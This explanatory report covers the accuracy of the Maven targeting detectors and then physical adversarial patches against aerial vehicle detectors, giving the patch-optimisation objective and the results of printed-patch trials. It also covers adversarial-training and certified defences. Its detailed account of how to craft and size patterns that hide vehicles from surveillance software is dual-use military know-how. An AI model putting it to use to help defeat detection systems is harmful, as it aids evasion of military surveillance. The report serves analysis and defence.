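| By February 2024 | Tests with the 18th Airborne Corps | Software 60%, analysts 84% | *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* |
| By February 2024 | Snow | Software 30% | Nordot |

The newest accuracy figure is almost three years old, and image models have improved greatly since, so today's detectors may well do better, but the government keeps their performance secret. In Via Satellite's *Despite Advances in AI Technology, it's Still Not 'Good Enough'* (2023), Mark Munsell, the NGA official in charge of the detectors, said commanders expected every identification to be right and every location to be accurate to two metres. "We're not there," he said. In 2026 Manson still described accuracy on Chinese ships as short of what anyone would want.

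### Why a clear picture is not enough

Over snow or jungle on a clear day, a detector can miss a vehicle that a person might easily find in the same image, because of what the detector learned to look for. Fog causes a different failure by keeping the vehicle's contrast from reaching the camera.

During training, a detector learns any feature that helps it match the labelled pictures, even if that feature has nothing to do with being a vehicle. In desert pictures, a truck is a dark, hard-edged shape on pale, smooth ground. A detector can score well by learning that pattern alone, and nothing in the training pictures will correct it.

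Suppose a simplified detector gives up to 4 points for a truck-like outline, 3 for being darker than the ground and 3 for sandy surroundings, and reports anything that reaches 6. A truck in the desert gets 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. The same truck in a snowy field, with snow on its roof, still gets 3 for its outline, but 0 for darkness and perhaps 1 for its surroundings, because snow is smooth like sand. Its total is 4, so the detector misses it. A bare, dark rock nearby gets 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 and becomes a false alarm. Real detectors combine thousands of features in more complicated ways, but they can make both kinds of error for the same reason.

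In jungle, by contrast, leaves produce edges and dark patches everywhere, so a vehicle's own edges no longer stand out. It is unclear how much of the fall from 70% to 30% the green background caused, because the objects in the Philippines were also different, as Manson notes. In Shaya's radar experiments, removing most of the background recovered only a small part of the accuracy lost in new places, so the background was probably not the whole problem in the Philippines either.

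With the turretless tanks, the object itself had changed. A tank without its turret loses much of the outline that distinguishes it from other tracked vehicles. Because the software could not tell wrecks from working tanks, it could not assess battle damage. An army without that assessment may fire again at a wreck or assume that a working tank has been destroyed.

### A thousand false alarms

Ten wrong detections per square kilometre may not sound like many. But take 100 km² of countryside containing 20 military vehicles, and a detector that finds 60% of them:

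true detections: 20 × 0.60 = 12

false detections: 100 × 10 = 1,000

Only 12 of the 1,012 detections, or about one in 84, are correct. The figure of 20 vehicles is an assumption, and the rates of 60% and ten per square kilometre may come from different versions of the software, so the result is an illustration rather than a measurement of Maven's accuracy.

It also assumes that 60% is the share of real vehicles that the software finds. If 60% were instead the share of detections that are correct, ten wrong detections per square kilometre would imply 15 correct ones, or 1,500 over the whole area. That is plausible for cars in a town but unlikely for tanks in open country.

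The same detector would be right far more often in an area full of targets. With 2,000 vehicles in the 100 km², it would make 1,200 true detections and the same 1,000 false ones, so 55% would be correct. A test that uses mostly pictures of crowded vehicle parks will therefore greatly overstate how well the detector performs when searching open country.

People check the detections before anyone attacks, which removes most of the errors. But if an analyst reviewing 1,012 detections accepts all 12 true ones and one in 100 of the 1,000 false ones, the final list has 12 real targets and ten mistakes. At ten seconds each, checking all 1,012 takes 2.8 hours. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* (2025) reports that NGA's director spoke in May 2025 of millions of detections a day. Checking one million at the same rate would take about 350 people an eight-hour shift.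 This workload tempts analysts to check faster, and one officer told Manson that agreeing with the software became a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept."

The platform can reduce these errors by adding a second kind of evidence, such as radio signals from the same spot. If that evidence wrongly supports one false detection in 100, independently of the analyst's mistakes, the ten errors fall to an average of 0.1. A decoy with a radio transmitter would fool both the analyst and the radio check.

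### Retraining overnight

Retraining addresses the cause of the failure, because the image already contains the information the model must learn to use. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American staff collected more satellite pictures, including many of the long column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv. They pressed Microsoft, Amazon and other suppliers to retrain the detectors overnight. Scores that had dropped to between 10% and 30% began to rise. By May, Kraus writes, the 18th Airborne Corps was frequently sending Ukraine the locations of possible targets, with a record of 267 in one day.

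That is good evidence that retraining made the system useful, but weaker evidence that it fixed the problem. People had reviewed the 267 locations, and nobody has published the detectors' score after retraining. Bloomberg reported the 30% figure for snow two years later. The figure may date from before the retraining, or snow may have remained difficult.

The column was also unusually easy to photograph, with many intact vehicles in the open on a known road. A detector trained on those pictures would presumably improve more at finding columns on roads than at finding a single tank under trees. Retraining for new conditions can also make a detector worse in the old ones. The drone detector trained on fog, for example, lost accuracy in clear air.

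Labelling is another bottleneck, since training one model might take 10,000 correctly labelled images. Maven first used volunteers from the armed services, who labelled inconsistently and sometimes got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the pictures. NGA now has a labelling contract worth about $700 million. Haste also makes it harder to notice if an opponent has tampered with the data.

Someone has to notice that a detector is failing before anyone can retrain it. Probasco describes soldiers who saw performance slip as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. A small local test would make noticing such failures depend less on luck. If analysts mark 50 vehicles in new pictures, a detector with a true detection rate of 60% will usually find between about 46% and 74% of them, so a fall to 30% would be obvious. The vehicles should come from different scenes,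 because 50 tanks in one column are closer to a single test than to 50 independent ones.

Because even overnight retraining comes too late for the first day of a war, the United States began a large effort in 2023 to collect pictures of Chinese ships in advance. The resulting software recognised a Chinese destroyer in a demonstration for the US military's highest-ranking officer. But on a small drone boat with a single camera, a drop of sea spray on the lens can interrupt the tracking.

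### Higher thresholds and declining to decide

Raising the confidence threshold is quicker than retraining because it changes only one number. Suppose it cuts false alarms in the 100 km² from 1,000 to 100, and true detections from 12 to 8. The analysts' work falls by about nine-tenths, but only 8 of the 108 detections are right, and the software misses 12 of the 20 vehicles. For half the detections to be right, false alarms would have to fall to 8, or 1/125 of the original number.

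A threshold works only if real targets tend to score higher than everything else, and distribution shift can reverse that order. In the toy example, the snowy truck scored 4 and the rock scored 6, so any threshold low enough to detect the truck also flags the rock. Raising the threshold from 6 to 7 removes the rock but still misses the truck, and the user may well trust the map more because it looks cleaner.

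Software can also be designed to leave uncertain cases undecided. The simplest method uses two thresholds and sends everything that scores between them to an analyst, but it still misses a vehicle that scores below both. A more useful check compares the colours and textures of the whole image with those in the training data. If they are not similar, the map shows that area as unsearched instead of empty.

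The drawback is that the software rejects images most often where people most need its help. A strict check might have rejected nearly every image of Ukraine in February 2022. Analysts would then have had to search them all without help, though they would have known they needed to. A loose check would let through images that the detector misreads, so somebody still has to tune it on pictures from new places. NGA is running a pilot scheme to accredit image models for robustness and reliability. If each accreditation listed the terrain and seasons in which the model had passed, the platform could apply a basic version of this check by comparing them with the place and date of each image.

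### The case for Maven

The best argument for Maven is that it misses different things than human analysts do. As American forces were about to launch a drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected the shepherd in less than a second. During a live raid in Somalia, a detector picked out someone hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen.

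These are single cases, and nobody has published how many bushes the software marked as people in the same videos. False alarms matter much less when a detector watches one small place. At ten per square kilometre, a scene 100 metres square would produce one false alarm in every ten looks, though that rate comes from Ukraine and may not apply to people in drone video. If the detector is meant to warn that a civilian may be present, a low threshold makes sense, because a false alarm causes a short delay while a miss can lead to a death.

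People and software together could also find more than either does alone. If analysts find 84% of objects and the software finds 60%, and their misses are independent, together they miss only 0.16 × 0.40, or about 6%. The true figure is probably higher, since a tank under trees is hard for both to spot. Maven's supporters add that software can search areas no team of analysts could cover, and a person can then check what it finds.

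An American drone strike killed ten Afghan civilians in Kabul in 2021. Maven played no part in the strike, but one member of its team argued that the civilians would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone video sooner. That could be true if the error had been a failure to see someone, but detectors do not show who people are or what they intend.

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that during the October 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor, Barakat, said he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. The friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim. Even if his account is right, the detector made no mistake, because it correctly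 marked a vehicle.

Shabibi argues there is no evidence that Maven has made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. The records needed to check this may not exist. A US military spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in particular airstrikes, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Without that information, investigators cannot compare strikes that relied on a detector with those that did not.

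## Printed patterns that hide vehicles from aerial detectors

Adversarial patches are printed patterns placed on or near an object to make a detector miss or misname it. Researchers have tried to use them to make detectors miss vehicles deliberately, as snow and jungle did to Maven's detectors by accident. The patches work very well when software pastes them into stored pictures, but when researchers print them and film them from the air, the results range from fairly good to useless.

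### From altered pixels to a printed turtle

The first adversarial examples, in 2013, were changes to the pixels of stored images, too small for a person to notice. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) points out why these are of limited use in war: an attacker who can edit images inside an opponent's network could do far more damage in other ways.

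An attacker who cannot alter the detector's digital images has to change the scene itself. When researchers first printed altered images and photographed them, much of the effect disappeared, especially from new angles and distances. In 2017 Athalye and colleagues addressed this by choosing a pattern that worked on average over many simulated views, and 3D-printed a turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle. In the same year Brown and colleagues introduced the adversarial patch, which confines the pattern to one area, such as a sticker. By 2019 another team had printed a patch that hid the person holding it from a detector.

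### How software chooses the pattern

Most of the aerial experiments use some version of this objective:

P* = arg min over P of { E[ max S(A(x, P, t)) ] + δ·N(P) + γ·V(P) }

P is the pattern, stored as a grid of colours, and x is an aerial photograph. The symbol t stands for randomly chosen conditions, such as the pattern's apparent size, its rotation and the brightness of the light. A(x, P, t) is the photograph after software has pasted the pattern onto or beside the vehicles under those conditions. S is the set of confidence scores the detector produces for that photograph, and max is the highest of them. E is the average over many photographs and conditions.

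The other two terms keep the pattern printable. N(P) grows when the pattern contains colours that a printer cannot reproduce, and V(P) grows when neighbouring pixels differ sharply. The weights δ and γ set how much these two terms count. "Arg min" means that P* is the pattern that makes the whole expression as small as possible.

The search usually starts from random colours. The software calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the total, adjusts every pixel slightly to improve it, and repeats this many times. Unlike ordinary training, which adjusts the model, this process changes only the picture.

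The average is what makes a pattern usable outdoors. Suppose one pattern cuts a car's score from 0.9 to 0.05 at one distance but does nothing at three others, which gives an average of 0.69. A second pattern cuts the score to 0.4 at all four distances. The second wins, and if the detector reports anything above 0.5, it hides the car every time. (The numbers are invented.)

Averaging also weakens the pattern. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) measured this effect in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, using a model that marks which pixels belong to a vehicle. A pattern made for a single picture, with no limits on its colours, made the model miss 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the area it covered, compared with 6.5% for a pattern that had to work on every vehicle.

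### Aircraft in satellite pictures

Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, applied the method to aircraft, which are hard to cover with nets. The team included researchers from the Dutch defence ministry and TNO, a Dutch research institute. They expected armies to have software screen drone pictures and show an operator only what it detects, so the operator would not see an aircraft that the software missed.

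The team pasted patches onto aircraft in images from satellites and Google Earth, then ran YOLOv2, a common detector, on 850 test images. They scored the detector by average precision, out of 100, and counted its detections in the unaltered images as correct. The larger patch was a fifth as wide and a fifth as high as the box around the aircraft, so it covered 4% of the box. It cut the score to 5.6, but random noise of the same size also cut it to 52.3, because covering part of an aircraft makes it harder to recognise whatever the pattern. The smaller patch gives better evidence that the pattern itself misled the detector. It covered only 1% of the box and cut the score to 37.8, while noise of the same size cut it only to 94.0.

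More practical patches were less effective. A patch lying next to the aircraft reduced the score only to 83.3, compared with 99.0 for noise, and a less colourful patch also had much less effect. The larger patch, when shrunk to the size of the smaller one, lowered the score by 24 points more than noise did, while the patch made for that size lowered it by 56 points more.

The Dutch team did not print any patches, but they argued that a printed patch would probably have a similar effect because they had varied the patch's rotation, contrast and noise during the search.

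### Three cars in Adelaide

In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested printed patches meant to hide cars from YOLOv3, a detector they had retrained on overhead pictures of cars. They put a poster about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on a car's roof, or laid three long strips on the ground around the car. They filmed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. The footage covered three cars and included 5,783 frames with patches and 1,568 without.

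The results, as falls in the detector's confidence score, were:

| Place and position | Random pattern, simulated | Chosen pattern, simulated | Chosen pattern, filmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side street, on the roof | 29% | 71% | 66–80% |
| Side street, around the car | 22% | 81% | 25–57% |
| Car park, on the roof | 51% | 88% | 25–79% |

A car that normally scores 0.9 drops below a threshold of 0.5 if its score falls by more than 44%. The roof posters in the side street were therefore strong enough to hide a car in a typical frame, and some did so while the car was moving. The ground strips worked best in simulation, but the roof posters worked better on film. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, suggest this is because a poster moves with the car, while strips are easily misaligned or partly hidden.

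The experiment lacked one important comparison, because nobody filmed a random poster. In the simulated car park, a random pattern cut scores by 51%. On film the chosen pattern cut the white car's score by 25% and the grey car's by 49%, so simply covering the roof might explain both falls. The two measures are not quite the same, but the doubt is reasonable. Woo and Lee's own simulation points the same way. Average precision fell from 56% to 6% with the chosen roof pattern, but a random one already brought it down to 20%. (Their table of filmed results repeats the figures of Du and colleagues, so it is not a second physical test.)

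The test conditions also favoured the attackers, who had full knowledge of the detector and built each pattern from photographs of the same street or car park where they later tested it.

### Thermal cameras and newer detectors

Ink that changes a vehicle's colour may not change how it looks to a thermal camera. *CDUPatch* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a printed pattern that also appears in thermal images, because some colours absorb more sunlight than others and become warmer. The team, whose lead authors work at the Chinese Academy of Military Science, put the pattern on a 1.2-metre foam board on car roofs and filmed it from drones with colour and thermal cameras. Their detectors included YOLOv8, a much newer model than the one in Adelaide, and they report that the board worked across different distances, views and places. The heat pattern depends on sunshine, so it should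 fade after dark, when thermal cameras are most useful.

The strongest thermal results come from much shorter distances. In *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026), people wore cold patches in front of a thermal camera, and YOLOv3 missed them 93% of the time. The patches always worked up to 6 metres but worked less often by 8.4 metres, because the people took up fewer pixels. *AdvDyn* (2026) reports that the edges of fixed thermal patches also blur and their temperature drifts, and it proposes surfaces that change how strongly they radiate when a current is applied. *MEC-Patch* (2026) extends work on combined visible and thermal patches to YOLOv11.

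Shrestha and colleagues ran the most careful of the recent tests. They measured which colours their printer could produce, made the pattern from those, and compared every result with a plain decal of the same size. In simulation, from almost directly overhead, the pattern defeated one pixel-marking model 69% of the time at heights of 19 to 30 metres, but only 4% of the time at 50 to 63 metres. The success rate also fell as the camera tilted, from 29% near vertical to zero at more than 60 degrees off vertical.

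The camera's resolution explains much of the effect of height. If each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, a two-metre decal is only 36 pixels wide, and the camera averages away any detail smaller than a pixel. At twice the height with the same lens, the decal is 18 pixels wide.

The pattern hardly worked against detectors that draw boxes. It never beat the plain decal by more than 2.6 percentage points, even on a detector the researchers had used to make it. This result is much weaker than the one from Adelaide, perhaps because the pattern had to suit many vehicles and views and use realistic colours and shapes.

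The team then printed the decal and photographed it on two die-cast model vehicles, at distances that simulated heights of about 20 to 50 metres. The decal failed in all 21 pairs of pictures. If its true success rate were above 13.3%, the chance of 21 straight failures would be below 5%. But the pairs came from only seven camera positions. If pictures from the same position tend to fail together, the test is closer to seven independent trials, and the 13.3% limit rises to about 35%. The decal is therefore probably not highly effective, but the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

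### How much the attacker must know

All these searches need a model to test the pattern against. Researchers call an attack white-box if the attacker has the target model, and black-box if the attacker has to build a substitute and hope the pattern also works on the target.

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND (2022) measured how much an attacker gains from knowing the target network. They used a small network that classified tiny pictures of everyday things with 73% accuracy. A white-box attack, which uses full knowledge of the network, cut its accuracy to 8%. An attacker who knew neither the network's design nor its training data still cut it to 18%, so secrecy preserved only ten percentage points of accuracy. However, the attack altered stored pixels, so the result is a poor guide to how well posters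 on trucks would work.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) reports that digital patches cut average precision by up to 88% on known detectors and 85% on unknown ones. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world*, found that patterns placed around a target also worked well on detectors they weren't designed against. Shrestha and colleagues found such transfer much harder to predict. Their decal succeeded 15% of the time on SegFormer-B0, the pixel-labelling model they had used to make it, 2% on SegFormer-B2, a larger model from the same family, and 43% on CLIPSeg, a different kind of model that finds whatever a written prompt describes.

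An attacker can make a pattern more likely to work by designing it against several models at once. But an army that paints its trucks gets no feedback from the enemy's drones on whether the pattern worked, and the enemy can change its model at any time. Zhang and colleagues advise the American military to protect its training data and model parameters so that attackers have to guess at them.

### A Jeep in the desert

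The same RAND researchers also tested printed patches in the Californian desert. A drone flying at up to 400 feet (about 120 metres) followed a Jeep that carried patches on its roof or drove past others on the ground. The largest patches were four feet square. In earlier tests on stored images, digital versions of the patches had cut detection rates to nearly zero.

The team published two accounts of what happened next that do not quite agree. In the technical paper, Hartnett and colleagues write that they could not find a single frame in which a patch worked as intended. In the RAND report, they make the milder claim that below about 100 feet the patches stopped the software from marking the Jeep correctly, and they give an example in which the detector split the Jeep into two objects. The accounts may differ because they use different definitions of success. The patches were supposed to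 create false detections on themselves and suppress real ones nearby, but in the example they did neither, and the Jeep was still detected.

Scale probably explains most of the failure. The team made one patch 160 pixels wide on satellite images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres, so it should have been 48 metres wide on the ground. The printed version was 1.2 metres wide, about 40 times too small. In a digital example, shrinking the picture by about a tenth cancelled the patch's effect. The team also averaged over different conditions for only one patch, and varied only its size.

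The desert test does not contradict the Adelaide test, because its attack was badly scaled. In Adelaide, Du and colleagues made their patterns at the right size, for one place, and with varied lighting and rotation. Hartnett and colleagues concluded from the desert test that such attacks posed no immediate threat to detectors of this kind. One badly scaled attack does not fully support that conclusion, though they did say that better-resourced work might change the result.

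### Obstacles outside the laboratory

A pattern can also degrade quickly outdoors. In the desert, sunlight glared off the Jeep, its wheels threw up dust, and trees hid parts of it, all of which changed the colours that reached the camera. A search for a pattern can simulate some of these effects, but simulating more of them does not always help. Du and colleagues found that patterns made with simulated rain, snow and fog did worse than patterns made without them, even when the test images contained that weather.

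Zhang and colleagues suggest that hiding something from a distant surveillance aircraft might take a pattern the size of a football field. That seems too pessimistic if the camera can zoom, because a long lens enlarges the pattern along with the vehicle. The pattern's effect depends on how many pixels it covers. At 30 centimetres a pixel, as in the satellite images, a 1.2-metre poster covers four pixels by four, which leaves almost no room for a pattern. The attacker does not choose the lens or the viewing angle, and a roof poster is hard to see from the side.

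Video gives a detector many chances to find a vehicle. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, at 30 frames a second, a patch that works in 99% of frames would still reveal the vehicle about every 3.3 seconds. This assumes that the failures are spread evenly. Neighbouring frames look almost the same, so a real patch might work for a minute and then fail for several seconds in a row. Tracking software could still use those seconds to pick up the vehicle.

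A second kind of sensor is a bigger obstacle, because a printed pattern has no effect on radar or on a receiver that detects the vehicle's radio signals, although radar has other weaknesses. But taking a vote among the sensors is not enough. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, which carried a camera, radar and a laser sensor. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, its software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times, and each time it discarded the record of her movement. Zhang and colleagues recommend software that keeps such a record even when the sensors disagree.

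People easily notice a bright printed patch on a truck. This is a serious problem when a drone pilot is watching live video, but less of one when software screens the images first, because people may never look at those in which it found nothing. Making the pattern less conspicuous also makes it less effective at fooling the detector. In one of Shrestha and colleagues' simulations, limits on detail, colour and design cut the patch's success rate from 4.2% to 0.1%.

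An attacker has simpler options than printed patterns. A net or a roof hides a truck from both people and software, whatever model the enemy uses. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) notes that, for an attacker who can get into the enemy's network, a cyber-attack on the AI system is often more practical than an adversarial example. Patches make most sense for stationary objects that are too large to cover, such as parked aircraft.

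## Training and certifying detectors against deception: DARPA's GARD and SABER programmes

Most of the detectors in those patch experiments had no defence against deception. DARPA, the agency that funds early-stage research for the US military, has started two programmes on the problem. GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception), announced in 2019, looked for ways to make learned models harder to fool. SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), announced in 2025, is meant to find out whether an opponent could fool the models in ground vehicles and drones the military may soon use.

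### What DARPA asked of GARD

When DARPA (2019) announced GARD, each existing defence against adversarial examples worked only against particular attacks. In the call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), the agency asked for a theory of why models are vulnerable, defences against broad classes of attack, and realistic tests. It planned 48 months of work in three phases.

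The call also set numerical targets. The main one was the share of lost accuracy that a defence recovers:

(M − P) / (N − P)

N is the model's accuracy without an attack, P is its accuracy under attack with no defence, and M is its accuracy under attack with the new defence. If an attack cuts a model's accuracy from 90% to 10% and a defence raises it to 66%, the defence has recovered 56 of the 80 lost points, a score of 0.7. DARPA wanted a score above 0.3 in the first phase, 0.7 in the second and 0.95 in the third.

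A second target compared the points a new defence recovered with those an existing defence recovered. By the last phase, DARPA wanted new defences to recover three times as many points for images and 100 times as many for sound and video. A defence can hardly recover more than the whole loss, so the factor of 100 was possible only if existing defences recovered about 1% of the loss or less. DARPA does not appear to have published final scores against any of these targets.

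GARD was basic research, and DARPA excluded attacks on military systems and military datasets. DARPA also told researchers to rely on published attacks rather than invent their own, although a real opponent has no such restriction. Each phase was to include at least one test in the physical world, but other tests were simulated. According to *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), the seventh evaluation used street scenes from a driving simulator, and software pasted the patches into the finished pictures.

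The programme's most visible products are free tools, which DARPA released in December 2021 (DARPA, 2021). DARPA's *GARD* page lists Armory, a program for running repeatable tests of defences, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences that IBM had started earlier. It also lists APRICOT, a set of about 1,000 photographs of printed patches in real scenes, and training material from Google. In March 2024 a DARPA official said that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). The Pentagon had requested $10 million for GARD in 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the work was ending.

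### Training on the worst case

The defence that DARPA singled out as promising in 2019 was adversarial training, in which software attacks a model while training it. The aim is to find

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable settings, x is a training image and y is its correct label. δ is a change to the image, and S is the set of changes the designers allow. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and E is the average over the training images.

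The software starts with the maximum, searching for the allowed change to each image that most increases the loss. It then adjusts the model's settings slightly to reduce the loss on that altered image, and repeats both steps many times. In an invented example, one version of a model has a loss of 0.1 on an ordinary picture and 3.0 after the worst allowed change, while another has losses of 0.3 and 0.8. Ordinary training would select the first version. Adversarial training would select the second, despite its higher loss on ordinary pictures, because its loss after the worst change is lower.

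Searching for the worst change slows training. If the search takes ten steps per image, training needs about eleven times as much computing. The search can also miss the worst change, so a model that resists every attack in training may still fail against a better attack.

The choice of S, the set of changes the model is trained to withstand, matters most. In the usual benchmark, no colour value may change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, a difference a person would hardly notice. Training within this limit doesn't prepare a model for a poster on a car roof, which changes a few pixels a great deal. DARPA's call makes the point that a defence protects only against the kind of change its designers chose.

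### Scores and their cost

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with ordinary ones. The RobustBench models date from 2018 to 2024. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain pictures, 32 pixels square, of 10 and 100 kinds of object respectively. ImageNet has larger photographs of 1,000 kinds.

| Test and allowed change | Average accuracy, no attack | Average accuracy, attacked | Best ordinary model, no attack | Average loss against a similar ordinary design |
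|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 87.5% | 53.4% | 99.5% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, total length 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 99.5% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 66.6% | 32.1% | 96.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 73.1% | 46.7% | 91.0% | 8.5 points |

The last column is the fairest measure of the lost accuracy, because the best ordinary models often have better designs as well as easier training. For about half the models, Bunzel used a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. On the first test, a loss of 7.6 points from a typical 96% roughly triples errors on ordinary pictures, from 4% to nearly 12%. A rise like that could produce a great many false alarms in a detector searching mostly empty ground.

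The most robust CIFAR-10 model does much better than the average, scoring 93.6% on ordinary pictures and 75.3% under attack. Attacks of this kind usually reduce an undefended model's accuracy to almost zero, so this model recovers about 76% of the lost accuracy. That would have met GARD's second-phase target but not its third-phase target, and CIFAR-10 pictures are far simpler than battlefield scenes. On CIFAR-100, one of the top models scores 42.3% under attack, recovering about 44% of the lost accuracy.

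### Why early defences failed

Many early defences scored well only because they were tested against poor attacks. Most attacks find the most damaging changes to an image with the same pixel-by-pixel calculation used to design patches. A defence can disrupt that calculation without making the model any better at recognising things.

For example, if the software rounds every brightness value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the model receives it, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect. The attack then can't work out which direction to change the pixels, so it fails and the defence appears to work. But an attacker who knows about the rounding can calculate the direction as if there were no rounding, then make changes large enough to survive it. If the defence relies on random changes instead, the attacker can average over many of them.

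An adaptive attack is designed to beat a particular defence. By about 2020 many designers were testing their defences against their own adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues found that outsiders could still break many of these defences. People who have just built a defence may not be the best at finding its weaknesses.

Evaluation changed in response. *RobustBench* tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that lowered the scores of almost all the defences AutoAttack's developers retested. It also accepts stronger results from outsiders and flags models whose AutoAttack score looks too high, because AutoAttack can miss weaknesses. The CIFAR-100 model listed at 42.3% had scored 44.8% under AutoAttack, before an attack adapted to its unusual filtering step lowered the score. The 42.3% comes from the strongest attack tried so far, so the true worst case may be lower.

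Defences against patches have had the same trouble. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested 11 defences on pictures of people, using 94 types of patch. Without a defence, the detectors' average precision was about 31 out of 100, and the best defence raised it to 77. Adaptive attacks got past several defences, including SAC, which looks for patches and blanks them out.

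Another defence, PAD, held up well but took about 30 seconds per image. Zheng and colleagues attribute its strength partly to a complicated internal model that makes the attacker's calculation difficult, and they attribute a different defence's resistance to its randomness. Complexity and randomness also made earlier defences look strong until someone found a better attack, so the results for both defences are encouraging but not conclusive.

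### Defending a detector that looks down on cars

*ARMOR* describes tests of several defences, including PAD, on detectors for cars seen from above. The team used the same kind of roof patches as the Adelaide experiment, and had only 780 training images from a side street. A military unit in a new place might well have no more than that. Adversarial training was unstable with so few images and gave bad results throughout.

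The team's own method is simpler than adversarial training because it does not search for the pattern that most disrupts the detector. It blacks out everything except the cars in some training images, so that the detector cannot rely on the background, and puts patches of random colours on the cars. The table gives the average confidence score for each car. A detector usually reports an object if its score is above 0.5.

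| Patch on the roof | No defence | Retrained on local images | Retrained with ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Digital, made for the undefended detector | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Digital, made for the detector under test | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Printed, made for the undefended detector | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.75 |

Ordinary retraining, which had helped Maven in new terrain, improved scores on clean images but gave no protection once the attacker had the retrained model. PAD also did badly, even though the patches were designed to fool the detector behind it, not PAD itself. In one example, PAD found and covered only one of two patches, and the detector still missed the car with the covered patch.

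ARMOR's advantage is large, but the strongest of five variations the team then tried on its attack cut the average score from 0.62 to 0.48. That is just below the usual threshold, so the detector might miss about half the cars. In pictures blurred by motion, cars without patches scored 0.65 with ARMOR, compared with 0.95 after ordinary retraining, which is a serious drawback on a drone. The main test used just 63 images of one street, although the method also did well in a car park filmed from a drone.

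### A guarantee from random noise

Certified robustness offers a way to avoid the contest between defences and attacks. It is a mathematical guarantee that no input change within a stated limit will alter a model's output, whatever method an attacker uses.

The best-known way to get such a guarantee for a large network is randomized smoothing. The software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and reports the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. If a share p of the noisy copies get the winning answer, that answer cannot change as long as the attacker's alteration is smaller than

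R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. For p = 0.99 it is about 2.33, so with σ = 0.5, R is about 1.16.

R limits the total length of the alteration. To find that length, square the change to every colour value, add up the squares and take the square root. The guarantee works because a small alteration barely moves the cloud of noisy copies, so most copies of the altered image could just as easily have come from the original. In the worst case, an alteration of length d reduces the winning share to

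Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

where Φ is the share of the bell curve below a given point. A change of length 0.5 takes 1 away from 2.33, which leaves the winning answer with at least 91% of the copies. At a length of 1.16 the share could drop to 50%, and the guarantee ends.

A printed patch is far outside this limit. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels has 7,500 colour values, because each pixel has three. Changing each value by 0.5 gives a length of

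√(7,500 × 0.5²) ≈ 43

or about 37 times the limit. An attacker who changes colours by that much can alter one pixel and stay within the guarantee, but not two. Spread evenly over an image of 640 by 640 pixels, the whole allowance comes to about a quarter of one brightness level out of 255.

More noise would raise the limit, but reaching 43 with p = 0.99 would take a σ of almost 19, nearly 19 times the full range from black to white, and no object would be recognisable. More agreement among the copies barely helps. The software can only estimate p from a sample, and even if all 1,000 copies agree, the sample shows with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.993. That raises R to only about 1.23.

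Smoothing is also slow, since classifying 1,000 copies of each frame in a video at 30 frames a second takes 30,000 classifications a second. In ARMOR's tests, smoothing did worse than ordinary retraining even against patches of random colours, which were not designed to fool anything. The average confidence score fell from 0.91 to 0.46.

### Guarantees against patches

Other methods limit where the attacker can change the image instead of how much. The attacker can put any colours in one small area, and the defender has to make sure that no such area can decide the result by itself.

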